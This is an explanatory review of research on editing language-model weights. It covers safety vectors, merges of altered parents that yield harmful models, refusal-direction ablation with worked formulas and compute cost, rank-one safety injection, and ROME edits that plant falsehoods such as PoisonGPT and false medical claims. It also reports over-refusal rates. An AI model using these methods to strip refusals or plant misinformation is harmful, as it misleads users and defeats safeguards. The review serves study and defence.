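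Next they fine-tuned two copies of the model, one to refuse and one to comply, changing only the weights of the top-ranked components. Subtracting the second copy from the first gave a safety vector that covers less than 5% of the model's weights. They added a multiple of this vector to the original model. The result is an ordinary model file that needs no extra computation when it runs, although making the vector required some training.

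The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B. As a check, they repeated the edit with the lowest-ranked components and kept everything else the same.

| Category | Harmful requests refused: original | Top-ranked components edited | Lowest-ranked components edited | Harmless requests refused: top-ranked | Lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 42.2% | 83.6% | 65.0% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Hate | 61.8% | 83.6% | 74.6% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
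| Health | 12.2% | 51.4% | 19.0% | 10.8% | 0.8% |
| Legal | 4.4% | 42.6% | 18.8% | 6.2% | 1.6% |
| Sexual | 8.4% | 63.8% | 46.2% | 7.2% | 1.8% |

The original model refused 1.2% to 1.4% of the harmless requests. The edit made it much stricter about crime with almost no increase in refusals of harmless requests, but in the health category the edited model refused about one harmless request in nine. Unqualified medical advice is harder to distinguish from ordinary health information than a burglary plan is from a question about locks. Selecting which components to edit helped. When the researchers edited the same kind of weights without selection, the model refused 86.0% of the crime requests but also 15.4% of the harmless ones.

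The team tested six Llama and Gemma models. After the edit, refusal of harmful requests ranged from 14.2% to 92.8%, depending on the model and category. The paper gives the range for harmless requests as 0.6% to 12.8%, though its full results include one case of 15.8%. These rates partly depend on how the team set the strength of each edit, which was to seek the most refusals possible under a cap on refusals of harmless requests. The two models tested for general ability stayed within 1.5 points of their original scores on a broad knowledge test and within 2.5 points in mathematics, but one lost 8.5 points on a test of following instructions. The team ran each edit only once and used automated judges to identify refusals, so small differences between results mean little.

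### When the danger appears only after merging

Testing the unsafe parents discussed so far would have given some warning before the merge. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, showed that someone can hide much of the danger from such a test. They altered both parents in pairs of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models, merged each pair, and tested the merged models on 520 harmful requests. The merged models gave harmful answers to between 71.9% and 85.4% of the requests, compared with 1.9% to 24.0% for merges of the same parents without the alterations.

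Some of the altered parents were much less safe than the originals, although the researchers describe the altered parents as safe on their own. The rate of harmful answers rose from 3.1% to 26.3% for one Llama 2 parent and from 1.0% to 23.3% for one Llama 3 parent. Someone who compared these models with the originals would have noticed the increase. The altered Mistral models gave harmful answers about as often as the originals, to roughly a quarter of requests or slightly fewer. The rates after merging may be closer to a worst case than a typical one, because the researchers used the merge settings that produced the most harmful answers wherever they had not fixed the settings.

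Both parents had been altered in this experiment, so an attacker would have to supply both and get somebody to combine them. Li and his co-workers also describe earlier attacks in which a hidden behaviour passes into the merged model and appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word. A defender can look for such a trigger in the input, but the behaviour in the newer study doesn't need one. In either case, whoever makes a merge has to test the merged model as well as its parents.

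### Is safety a separate part of the weights?

If safety were a separate component, some change to the weights would add or remove it without affecting anything else. Successful attempts to add safety give this idea some support. Bhardwaj et al. made one safety vector for each type of fine-tuning and used it unchanged on models trained for very different tasks. The vectors lowered the rate of unsafe answers in all of these models and did little harm to their new skills. Kasliwal et al. greatly increased refusal by changing less than 5% of the weights.

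These results show that a small change is enough to make a model refuse more, but not that the original safety training is stored in the same place. The vector might make a damaged model refuse again by restoring what fine-tuning removed, or by adding a new and cruder tendency to decline. The rate of unsafe answers would fall in both cases.

Kasliwal's check with the lowest-ranked components is direct evidence against a strict separation. If only the top-ranked components produced refusal, editing the lowest-ranked ones should have done very little, but in Llama 3.1 8B it raised refusal of crime requests from 42.2% to 65.0%. In Gemma-3-4B it raised refusal of sexual requests from 8.0% to 70.6%, almost as high as the 74.2% from the intended edit. The categories also overlap. In the Llama model, two categories shared on average nearly three quarters of their top-ranked components. Training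 can apparently produce refusal in many parts of a model, and some of these parts cause less over-refusal than others.

A more basic objection is that refusal is only one part of safety. A safe model should also recognise how serious a request is, answer harmless requests, and avoid volunteering something dangerous in reply to an innocent question. In the experiment by Choudhary's team, all four main merges looked successful by refusals alone, but they had lost most or all of the grading skill and refused between 19% and 27% of harmless requests, compared with about 7% for the base model.

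The collapse in grading may be less alarming than it looks. If the four grades were equally common, random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time, but the TIES merge scored 0.6%. This suggests that the model had mostly stopped giving grades, perhaps because it refused instead, and its activations might still distinguish mild from serious harm. The base model scored only 0.3% before any training on the task, so the merges lost a newly taught skill rather than one from the original developer's safety training. Still, a model that refuses to grade prompts can't help a user decide which medical questions need urgent attention.

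## How does removing a refusal direction work, and what else does it change?

Merging changes how often a model refuses by using weights from another model, whereas refusal ablation needs only the model itself. Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and colleagues describe the method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Hobbyists who apply it to the weights call it "abliteration".

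### The arithmetic of removing a direction

The refusal direction is the model's average activation on harmful requests it declines, minus its average activation on harmless requests it answers. Dividing this difference by its length gives the unit vector r.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose the average activation is (5, 3) for requests the model refuses and (2, −1) for those it answers. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by that length gives r = (0.6, 0.8).

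This formula removes r from an activation x:

x′ = x − r(r·x)

The term r·x multiplies the matching entries of r and x and adds the results, which measures how much of r the activation contains. For r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 3), r·x is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4. Subtracting 5.4 × r, or (3.24, 4.32), from x leaves x′ = (1.76, −1.32), which contains none of r.

The average for harmless requests, (2, −1), contains only 0.4 of r. Removing that moves it slightly, also to (1.76, −1.32). The two averages differed only along r, so without r they coincide. In a real model they match only approximately, and individual requests still differ in other directions. But later layers lose the signal that best separated requests the model should decline from those it should answer.

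Someone can apply this formula while the model runs, or change the weights so that r never appears. For each matrix W that writes to the residual stream, the edit is:

W′ = W − r rᵀ W

The superscript T means r is written as a row instead of a column. If W has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), it turns the input (2, 1) into (5, 3), the activation used above. The edited matrix has the rows (0.8, 0.16) and (−0.6, −0.12), and it turns the same input into (1.76, −1.32), the same result as the first formula.

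The residual stream is a running total, so if no matrix adds any of the refusal direction, r, to it, the total never contains r. Arditi and colleagues prove that editing the weights and removing r at run time therefore produce the same behaviour, though a law may treat them differently. They estimate that altering a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5 of compute. Unlike fine-tuning, the method needs no examples of harmful answers.

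### How well it removes refusal

The team studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. After ablation, these models refused far fewer of the 100 harmful instructions in JailbreakBench, a public test that covers ten categories, including malware, fraud and disinformation.

In a second test, HarmBench, each model received 159 harmful requests. The table shows the share that each model carried out, as judged by a classifier. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's first message.

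| Model | Unaltered, with system prompt | Ablated, with system prompt | Ablated, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's default system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful and illegal content, and the ablated Llama models still largely followed it. The prompt's wording only partly explains this, since the ablated Qwen 7B carried out 75.5% of the requests when given the same prompt. A system prompt offers little protection against someone who can edit the weights, because they can also delete the prompt.

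Adding the direction makes a model refuse harmless requests. When the researchers added r to Gemma 7B's activations, the model declined to list the benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The researchers also examined an adversarial suffix, a string of odd text that makes a model comply when a user appends it to a harmful request. In a small Qwen model, the suffix lowered the amount of r to roughly the level found in harmless requests. They tested only one suffix on one model, but the result links r to a way of defeating refusal without editing the model.

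### What else ablation changes

Arditi and colleagues gave each model six standard tests before and after ablation. On five of them, which cover general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, scores fell by less than 1% on average, and most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The main exception was Qwen 7B, whose mathematics score fell from 48.1% to 41.8%.

The sixth test, TruthfulQA, contains questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. All 13 models scored lower on it after ablation, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. The team points out that the questions cover conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse.

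In one example of this loss, the unaltered Llama 3 8B was asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, and it replied that there was no conclusive evidence that they are. The ablated version called this "the eternal question" and suggested reasons why governments might hide the truth. Rejecting a question's premise is different from refusing a request, but both require the model to resist what the user has asked for, so ablation may weaken both. But the ablated Llama 3 70B still explained that the Earth is round when asked for proof that it is flat.

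The same pattern appears in a much newer model. A widely downloaded ablated version of Qwen3.5-27B scores 83.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 84.4% for the original. On TruthfulQA it scores 34.5% against 40.3% when one answer is correct, and 51.4% against 58.3% when several can be. Its publisher calls the method crude, so a more careful ablation might lower the scores less.

Arditi and colleagues rejected any candidate direction whose removal noticeably changed the model's output on harmless requests. This is partly why the losses they report are small.

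The amount of damage also depends on how the direction is removed. The team compared ablation with a method that subtracts a fixed amount of the direction from every activation, however much of it the activation contains. They measured how well the altered models predicted text that the original models had written. For Llama 3 8B, the prediction error was 0.195 before any change, 0.213 after ablation and 0.441 after subtraction. Subtraction did more damage in all 13 models. It pushes harmless activations away from their usual values, whereas ablation barely changes an activation that contains little of r.

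Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that removing a safety-related direction also brought refusals of harmless requests close to zero, a side effect some users would consider an improvement.

### Is refusal really one direction?

Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction was enough to switch off refusal in the models they tested, though other directions may also be involved. They compared many candidates for each model, kept the most effective, and described the paper as an existence proof. They also left open what the direction represents, which might be something like "harm" or "danger" that normally leads to a refusal. There may be a further mechanism, because the ablated Llama 2 models still resisted most harmful requests when a system prompt told them to.

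*Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) summarises a rival description by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in which the directions that control refusal fill a cone. A cone is the set of all mixtures of several basic directions that give none of them a negative weight. If a and b are two of the basic directions, then 0.3a + 0.7b is in the cone. Any direction in the cone would affect refusal, so a search for the single best one would find a direction that works but describe only part of the structure.

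Joad and colleagues tested whether different kinds of refusal share a direction by computing one for each of the 11 categories mentioned earlier, in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The categories range from hate speech to requests that are too vague to answer or that assume the model has a body. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions were about 50 to 65 degrees apart and a few were nearly perpendicular, so by this measure refusal has several directions.

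The directions had much more similar effects when the researchers added them to the activations. At the strength they report, each of the 11 made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the requests it should decline and at least 93% of those it should answer. Differences are hard to see when a model refuses almost everything, but the team reports a similar trade-off at lower strengths. The wording of the refusals did vary. The direction from requests that treat the model as human produced reminders that it is a machine, while the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

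The researchers traced this similarity to the features that make up the directions. They used sparse autoencoders, programs that break an activation down into a few features from a large learned set. All the categories shared a small core of features, and each added some of its own that affected style or subject.

Removing directions gave less clear results. On a shared pool of requests that the models had refused, removing one category's direction stopped between 0% and 14.1% of refusals in Gemma, 14.1% and 39.1% in Llama 3, and 0.9% and 73.5% in Qwen. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 81.1%, 69.5% and 87.1%, respectively. The paper's discussion describes refusals of safety-related requests as collapsing once the safety direction is removed. This does not entirely match its results table, where removing the general safety direction stopped at most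 14.1% of refusals in any model.

The mixed direction is still a single direction, so someone can stop a model from refusing largely with one projection, provided the examples used to find the direction are varied enough. The disagreement with Arditi's team is mostly about how the model represents refusal, and much less about how easy refusal is to remove.

Zhao and co-workers found in 2025 that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal, at different positions in the text. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) builds on this finding. If the finding is right, an ablated model may still represent a request as harmful while complying with it.

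Zong and colleagues asked where in the weights refusal is stored. They used two pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models in each pair had the same design, but only one had safety training. The researchers copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into the other and counted how many harmful requests that model began to refuse.

Copying the feed-forward weights had a much larger effect than copying the attention weights. In one pair of models, the altered model refused 61 of 100 harmful requests after receiving the feed-forward weights, compared with 8 after receiving the attention weights. For harmless requests, it refused 33 of 100 and 2 of 100, respectively. The researchers chose requests on which the two original models disagreed, so these figures measure how much refusal carried over and would not hold for requests in general.

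Refusal was also unevenly spread through the layers. In smaller tests on both pairs, the team copied the feed-forward weights in blocks of four layers, each time choosing the block that raised refusal most. The same block, about a third of the way through the network, was chosen first every time. The blocks' effects did not add up, however. In the test with 100 harmful requests, copying six of the seven blocks produced 64 refusals, while copying all seven produced 61.

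This concentration may help explain why small changes to a model can damage its safety training. It makes little difference to refusal ablation, which edits every matrix that writes to the residual stream and so doesn't require finding where refusal is stored.

### Running the edit in reverse

If removing a direction makes a model comply, strengthening it should make the model refuse more. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, built a method on this idea called rank-one safety injection. It finds a direction s in the same way as r and changes each matrix that writes to the residual stream:

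W′ = W + α s w̄ᵀ

Here w̄ is the average of the rows of W, and α sets the strength of the edit. "Rank-one" means that the added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row, as is the matrix that ablation subtracts. For a given input, the edit adds s in proportion to the average of the entries in W's original output, so it pushes the model towards refusal only when that average is positive. The researchers offer an intuition for why the edit should work on a typical input, and rely on experiments to show that it does.

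After the edit, all nine chat models tested refused more of the 550 harmful questions in CATQA. Yi 6B's refusal rate rose from 81.3% to 99.5% and Llama 3.2 1B's from 79.5% to 92.7%, while Llama 2 7B had little room to improve because it already refused 99.8%. The edit also made the models harder to jailbreak. On WildJailbreak, a set of prompts written to get around safety training, Qwen2.5 7B's compliance rate fell from 90.7% to 36.7%.

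The edit reduced how often models answered harmless requests, mainly in the smallest ones. Qwen2.5 0.5B answered 98.6% of these requests before the edit and 91.4% after it, while models with 3 billion parameters or more lost at most 1.9 points. Scores on most ability tests barely changed, but TruthfulQA scores rose in all nine models, by 0.7 to 2.9 points. Ablation had lowered the same score in all 13 models it was tested on. Together, these results make it more likely that the direction affects how readily a model accepts a doubtful claim, as well as whether it refuses.

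The researchers also tried the method on four Dolphin models, which their developer had fine-tuned to ignore safety. The signal in these models was too weak to measure directly, so the researchers added a system prompt instructing the models to reject harmful requests, computed the direction, and then removed the prompt.

| Dolphin model | Harmful questions refused: before | After injection | After injection, direction computed without the prompt |
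|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.5% | 46.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.0% | 86.0% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8% | 100.0% | 88.9% |
| Mistral 24B | 64.4% | 92.0% | 47.8% |

The 8-billion-parameter Llama version refused every plainly worded question in CATQA, but it still complied with 82.3% of prompts that told it to play a character without rules, down from 90.3%. Abu Shairah and colleagues call this version fully re-aligned, which is too generous, though they do recommend using the method alongside other defences.

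The Dolphin experiment does not show whether injection could repair an ablated model, because the Dolphin models had lost their refusals through fine-tuning. Ablation is harder to undo from the altered weights alone. Once no matrix writes r, no prompt can bring it back into the activations, so someone repairing the model would probably need to compute r from the original model. Anyone with the repaired weights could then ablate them again.

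### Does ablation add ability or only make it available?

An ablated model may answer a question that the original refused, such as how to make a dangerous chemical. Most of the evidence suggests that the original could already have produced the answer, not that the edit made the model more capable.

The mathematics gives some reason to expect this. The edit removes one direction from the weights, and that direction comes from the model's own activations, so the edit adds no outside facts. Removing something can sometimes improve performance, for instance if refusals were interfering with ordinary work, but Arditi and colleagues found no sign of a general gain in their tests. Across the 13 models, MMLU scores changed by between −2.0 and +0.2 points.

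Epifantsev and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for hazardous knowledge using WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stands in for knowledge useful in building weapons. They gave each model the questions once with the answer options and once reworded as open questions. Llama refused about 10% of the open questions and Qwen about 1%. Neither model refused more than a handful when it only had to choose a letter.

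Both models also chose the correct letter about as often for questions they tended to refuse as for questions they always answered, so they had the knowledge before any edit. When the researchers removed the refusal direction from Llama, the model became less likely to refuse the open questions, and its probability of choosing the correct letter stayed essentially the same.

That last result is weaker than it looks. When Llama answered in multiple-choice form, its activations contained little more of the refusal direction than they did for harmless requests, so ablation had little to remove. Choosing the right letter is also easier than writing a correct multi-step procedure, so the experiment does not show how good an ablated model's full answers are. Both models were small.

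An ablated model can also answer a harmful request without giving useful information. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the ablated Gemma 7B described a mixture based on baking soda and citric acid, and the classifier judging the answer rated it safe. A more capable model could provide more harmful information, so the danger of ablation depends heavily on what the model learned in its original training.

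Knowledge that a model withholds is of little use to someone seeking dangerous help, but ablation can make it available with almost no compute. A multiple-choice test such as WMDP could miss this change completely, because an ablated model would score about the same as the original even though it would answer open-ended questions that the original declined.

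## Can a single fact be rewritten in a model's weights, and can falsehoods be planted that way?

Refusal ablation changes which requests a model answers, while knowledge editing targets a single fact, as in the earlier example of moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It is a "locate-then-edit" method, in which researchers look for the part of the network that recalls a fact, then change the weights there.

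### Looking for a fact

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". In the first run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save its activations. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower", which makes "Paris" a much less likely answer. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one saved activation. If "Paris" becomes likely again, that activation carried information about the fact. Repeating the third run for each layer and token maps where the information passes.

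The team traced 1,000 statements through GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation recovered up to 8.7 of those points, and worked best in a middle layer at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring only the feed-forward blocks' contribution there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject, and that attention later copies the information to the point where the model produces its answer.

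### Overwriting one entry

A feed-forward block contains two weight matrices. The first turns the incoming vector into a vector that Meng and colleagues call a key. The second matrix, W, multiplies the key to produce the block's output, which they call a value. On this view, W works like a lookup table. The words "Eiffel Tower" produce a key, and W returns a value that contains the model's stored information about the tower.

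ROME leaves the key as it is and changes W so that this key returns a new value:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) ÷ ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here k\* is the subject's key and v\* is its new value. The term v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the new value and the one W currently returns for k\*. The formula changes W so that the more a key resembles k\*, the more of this gap is added to its value. C, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia articles, records which directions are common among the keys that ordinary text produces. Of all the changes that give k\* its new value, this one disturbs the values of other keys the least. The added matrix has rank one, like the matrix that refusal ablation subtracts, but ROME changes only one of the model's weight matrices.

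A small example shows how an edit can change the values of other keys. Suppose W has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so that the key k\* = (2, 1) returns (5, 3), and the editor wants it to return (5, 8). For simplicity, let C be the identity matrix, so it has no effect. The gap is (0, 5), and dividing it by the dot product of k\* with itself, which is 5, gives Λ = (0, 1). The edited matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (3, 2), and k\* now returns (5, 8). The key (1, −2) is perpendicular to k\* and still returns (0, −1). But the key (1, 1) is not perpendicular to k\*, and its value changes from (3, 2) to (3, 5). An edit to the Eiffel Tower could affect other Paris landmarks in the same way if their keys are similar.

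Finding k\* takes only forward passes. The short gradient search mentioned earlier finds v\* by adjusting a candidate value, in at most 20 steps, until "Rome" becomes the likely answer. The search penalizes changes to the model's description of what the Eiffel Tower is. For GPT-2 XL, the whole edit takes about two seconds on one graphics chip.

The same steps would also take little compute on the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier table. If each gradient step processes 400 tokens, the search takes at most 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 8,000, or about 4 × 10^14 FLOP. Estimating C from 100,000 tokens adds 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP, though the editor can reuse C for later edits. The total is less than a hundred-millionth of one-third of the original training compute.

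Two later methods build on ROME. MEMIT, from an overlapping team, can insert many facts at once. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) explain in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that for a single fact, MEMIT differs from ROME only in spreading the change over several layers. AlphaEdit (Fang and colleagues, 2025) aims to protect what the model already knows. In the example above, the key (1, −2) kept its value because it was perpendicular to the row that the edit added. AlphaEdit restricts the change so that a large set of keys the editor wants to preserve are also perpendicular to what the edit adds. This restriction is called a null-space constraint.

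### Three tests of an edit

Researchers usually test an edit for efficacy, generalisation and locality. Suppose someone has edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Efficacy means the model completes the sentence used for the edit with "Rome". Generalisation means it gives the same answer to a differently worded question, such as "Which city would you visit to see the Eiffel Tower?" Locality means it still places the Louvre in Paris.

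Meng and colleagues built a set of 21,919 false statements called CounterFact to measure all three. The table gives their results for GPT-2 XL.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |

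ROME was the only method that did well on all three tests. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote about him as a physician, and its answer about the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, did not change. But the scoring was lenient, because an edit counted as effective if the false answer became more probable than the true one, even if the model would have written something else.

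### Does an edit have to hit the right place?

ROME worked best in the middle layers, where causal tracing had also found the strongest average effects. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that those layers store facts. Hase and colleagues tested whether, for each individual fact, editing works best at the layer where tracing finds the strongest effect. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly, then edited each fact at several layers.

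The tracing results barely predicted where an edit would succeed. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this only to 94.8%. At ROME's default layer, edits worked slightly less well for facts with stronger traces there. ROME also changed many facts that seemed to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. The team repeated the test with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

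Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers add to the residual stream. They leave this as a hypothesis, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, and it is unclear why information could enter at so many points. Their tests used short English prompts and models of at most 6 billion parameters. Even so, a successful edit is poor evidence that the researchers have found where a model keeps a fact. Researchers also don't need to find that place before making an edit. *CounterMoral* (2026), which applies ROME to moral judgements, skips causal tracing and edits a default layer.

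### Does the rest of the model's knowledge follow?

A change to one fact should carry over to related facts. If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, it would also be in Italy and belong on a list of Roman landmarks. But Meng and colleagues found that ROME's edits hold in only one direction. A model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

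Some implications of an edit do carry over. When the team edited a model to place New York's Liberty Island in Scotland, the model's description of the island's surroundings included Loch Lomond, a Scottish lake that the edit had not mentioned.

A test called portability gives a rough measure of this. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) used ROME to insert false statements into five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For statements on everyday subjects, the models gave the false answer to 45% to 90% of direct questions and 23% to 72% of portability questions. For specialised scientific statements, the rates were 52% to 83% on direct questions and 6% to 29% on portability questions. The portability questions could be quite easy. In the paper's example, the edit is about vaccines and the question asks about immunizations, which is closer to a synonym than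 an implication. A model that fails such a question would probably do worse on one that takes several steps of reasoning.

### What happens under realistic conditions?

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested whether editing can correct a model's mistakes in ordinary use. They collected 19,249 questions from three public question-answering datasets and edited the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to correct its answers, one question at a time. The average success rate across six editing methods was 38.5%, compared with about 96% reported in earlier studies.

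That average includes GRACE, which succeeded on only 1.2% of questions. ROME succeeded on 58.5%, MEMIT on 55.2%, and a fine-tuning method called FT-M on 61.1%. On Llama 3 8B, ROME reached 69.1%. ROME, MEMIT and FT-M still work more often than not on a single fact, but their success rates are much lower than the earlier figures.

Most of the gap comes from how researchers had tested the edits. Earlier tests often fed the model the correct first word of an answer before it produced the second, so one mistake could not lead to another. They also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. Yang and colleagues let the model write until it stopped. One edited model correctly named the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating his name. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends, replied that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. In one comparison on Llama 3 8B, ROME's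 success rate was 95.4% when the researchers cut off the answers and 47.8% when they did not.

The stricter test counts both repeating a correct name and giving the wrong one as failures. Repetition is the milder failure, but rambling makes an edited model less useful and could make a planted falsehood easier to notice.

Repeated edits did far more damage. After 1,000 edits in a row, ROME's success rate was 0.1% on all three models tested, and the models preserved at most 2.8% of their answers to unrelated questions. FT-M still succeeded on 22.9% to 53.1% of its edits but damaged most unrelated answers. MEMIT did better when it made all the edits in one batch, though no batch test reached 30% success on 1,000 edits. In a smaller experiment with 100 MEMIT edits split into five batches, later batches undid earlier ones and became less effective themselves.

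Editing is therefore a poor way to keep a model's knowledge up to date. But the damage from repeated edits does little to stop someone from planting a falsehood to mislead users, since that may take only one edit.

### Planted falsehoods

In July 2023, the company Mithril Security demonstrated how a falsehood might reach the public. *PoisonGPT*, by its researchers Huynh and Hardouin, describes altering GPT-J to give misinformation on one subject while keeping its performance on others. They used ROME, according to Tech Newsday's *Mithril Security employs AI model to spread misinformation* (2023). The altered model gave a false answer about who first landed on the Moon.

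The company uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the research lab that made GPT-J. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI problems, the company warned on the model's page that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but did not disclose that the model was rigged to spread disinformation. Huynh and Hardouin report that standard benchmarks did not detect the change. The demonstration shows that someone could publish such a model, but it does not measure how many people would download it and believe the answer.

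In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) used an edit of the same kind as ROME to insert 1,025 false biomedical statements, changing about 1.1% of a model's weights. The false completions became much more probable and the correct ones less probable, even when the researchers reworded the prompt. The models predicted ordinary text as well as before, so a general test of quality would have missed the edits.

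Han's team also tested Llama 3 8B with 1,048 false statements based on questions from the US medical licensing examination. The edited model's answer differed from the original model's on 36.0% of them. That figure counts any changed answer, so the share that matched the planted falsehood could be lower. The team's main success score measures the proportion of matching tokens, so it can give credit for a partly correct match, a weakness that Yang and colleagues later criticised.

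The researchers also report that the falsehoods persisted through a conversation that moved to other subjects and back, which is unsurprising because a conversation does not change a model's weights. A harder test would be whether a planted falsehood survives fine-tuning by another developer, which is common with medical models.

The same kind of edit can weaken refusals. Han and colleagues changed the weights of one feed-forward layer in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, which raised the success rate of attacks from 2% to 58% on a public set of harmful requests.

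Chen's team found that after they inserted one biased sentence into Llama 3 8B, with ROME or by fine-tuning, the model gave more biased answers about other groups as well. For instance, an edit that expressed a stereotype about women also increased biased answers about race and religion. Locality tests that cover only neighbouring facts could miss such a change.

These edits barely changed scores on ordinary benchmarks. After a single false statement inserted with ROME, Llama 3 8B's average scores on two tests of knowledge and two of reasoning fell by at most 1.3 points. One false answer about the Moon would hardly affect a test with thousands of questions, so a tester would need to ask about the edited subject to find the change.

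### Can anyone find or undo an edit?

An edit is easier to detect by examining the weights than by running benchmarks. Someone with both the edited model and the original can subtract one from the other. A single ROME edit changes only one matrix, and the difference has rank one, which is a very unusual pattern. Detection is harder without the original, or if someone has also fine-tuned the model and changed many other weights. Working out which original a model came from is a separate problem.

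Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, trained a model to produce the answer that an edit had inserted, such as "Rome", from the altered matrix alone. They then tried to reverse the edit without using any information about it. The table shows their results for ROME.

| Model | New answer identified | New answer identified, unfamiliar types of fact | Original output restored |
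|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 99.7% | 94.5% |
| GPT-J 6B | 97.6% | 94.4% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 91.2% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 87.5% | 62.9% |

These figures depend on favourable conditions. The researchers knew which matrix had been edited, and each matrix contained only one edit. They also trained the detector on 600 other edits of the same model. Making those edits requires the original weights, and someone who has the original weights could compare the two models instead. The detector identifies the new answer but not the full statement, so an investigator who finds "Rome" would still need to work out that the edit was about the Eiffel Tower.

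The reversal method needs no training. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition splits any matrix into rank-one pieces, ordered from largest to smallest. An edit has to be strong to override what the model would otherwise produce, so it tends to show up in the largest pieces. Removing a few of those removes much of the edit. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece pointed in almost the same direction as the change ROME had made. In Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the edit was spread over several pieces, which helps explain why reversal worked less well.

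Removing an edit was also easier than restoring the original answer. With the settings that restored the most answers, Llama 3 gave the planted answer in 6.5% of cases and its original answer in only 80.0%. In one Qwen2.5 example, the model still named Nissan as the maker of the BMW 5 Series. The number of pieces to remove varied between models, and the best results in the table come from trying up to 15. A defender who did not know the original answers would have no direct way to choose the best number.

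Youssef and colleagues also looked for a sign that a model had been edited. They removed different numbers of pieces and counted how many distinct outputs the model gave for the same text. The average was 2.46 for edited versions of GPT-J and 1.37 for the original, but the gap was smaller for Llama 3, at 1.84 and 1.36. Counting outputs might therefore work as a test, but these averages don't show how often it would misclassify an unedited model. The team reports that its methods also extend to MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and that reversal works on models with several edits.

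### Are there easier ways to make a model spread falsehoods?

Someone who runs a chatbot can put a false statement in its system prompt instead of editing its weights. Chen and colleagues compared editing with putting the false statement in the prompt. The table shows how often each model then gave the false answer to a direct question on an everyday subject. Before any change, the models did so 1% to 5% of the time.

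| Model | ROME | Fine-tuning one layer | Statement in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 88% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85% | 29% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 73% | 35% | 95% |
| Alpaca 7B | 45% | 78% | 94% |
| Vicuna 7B | 75% | 71% | 97% |

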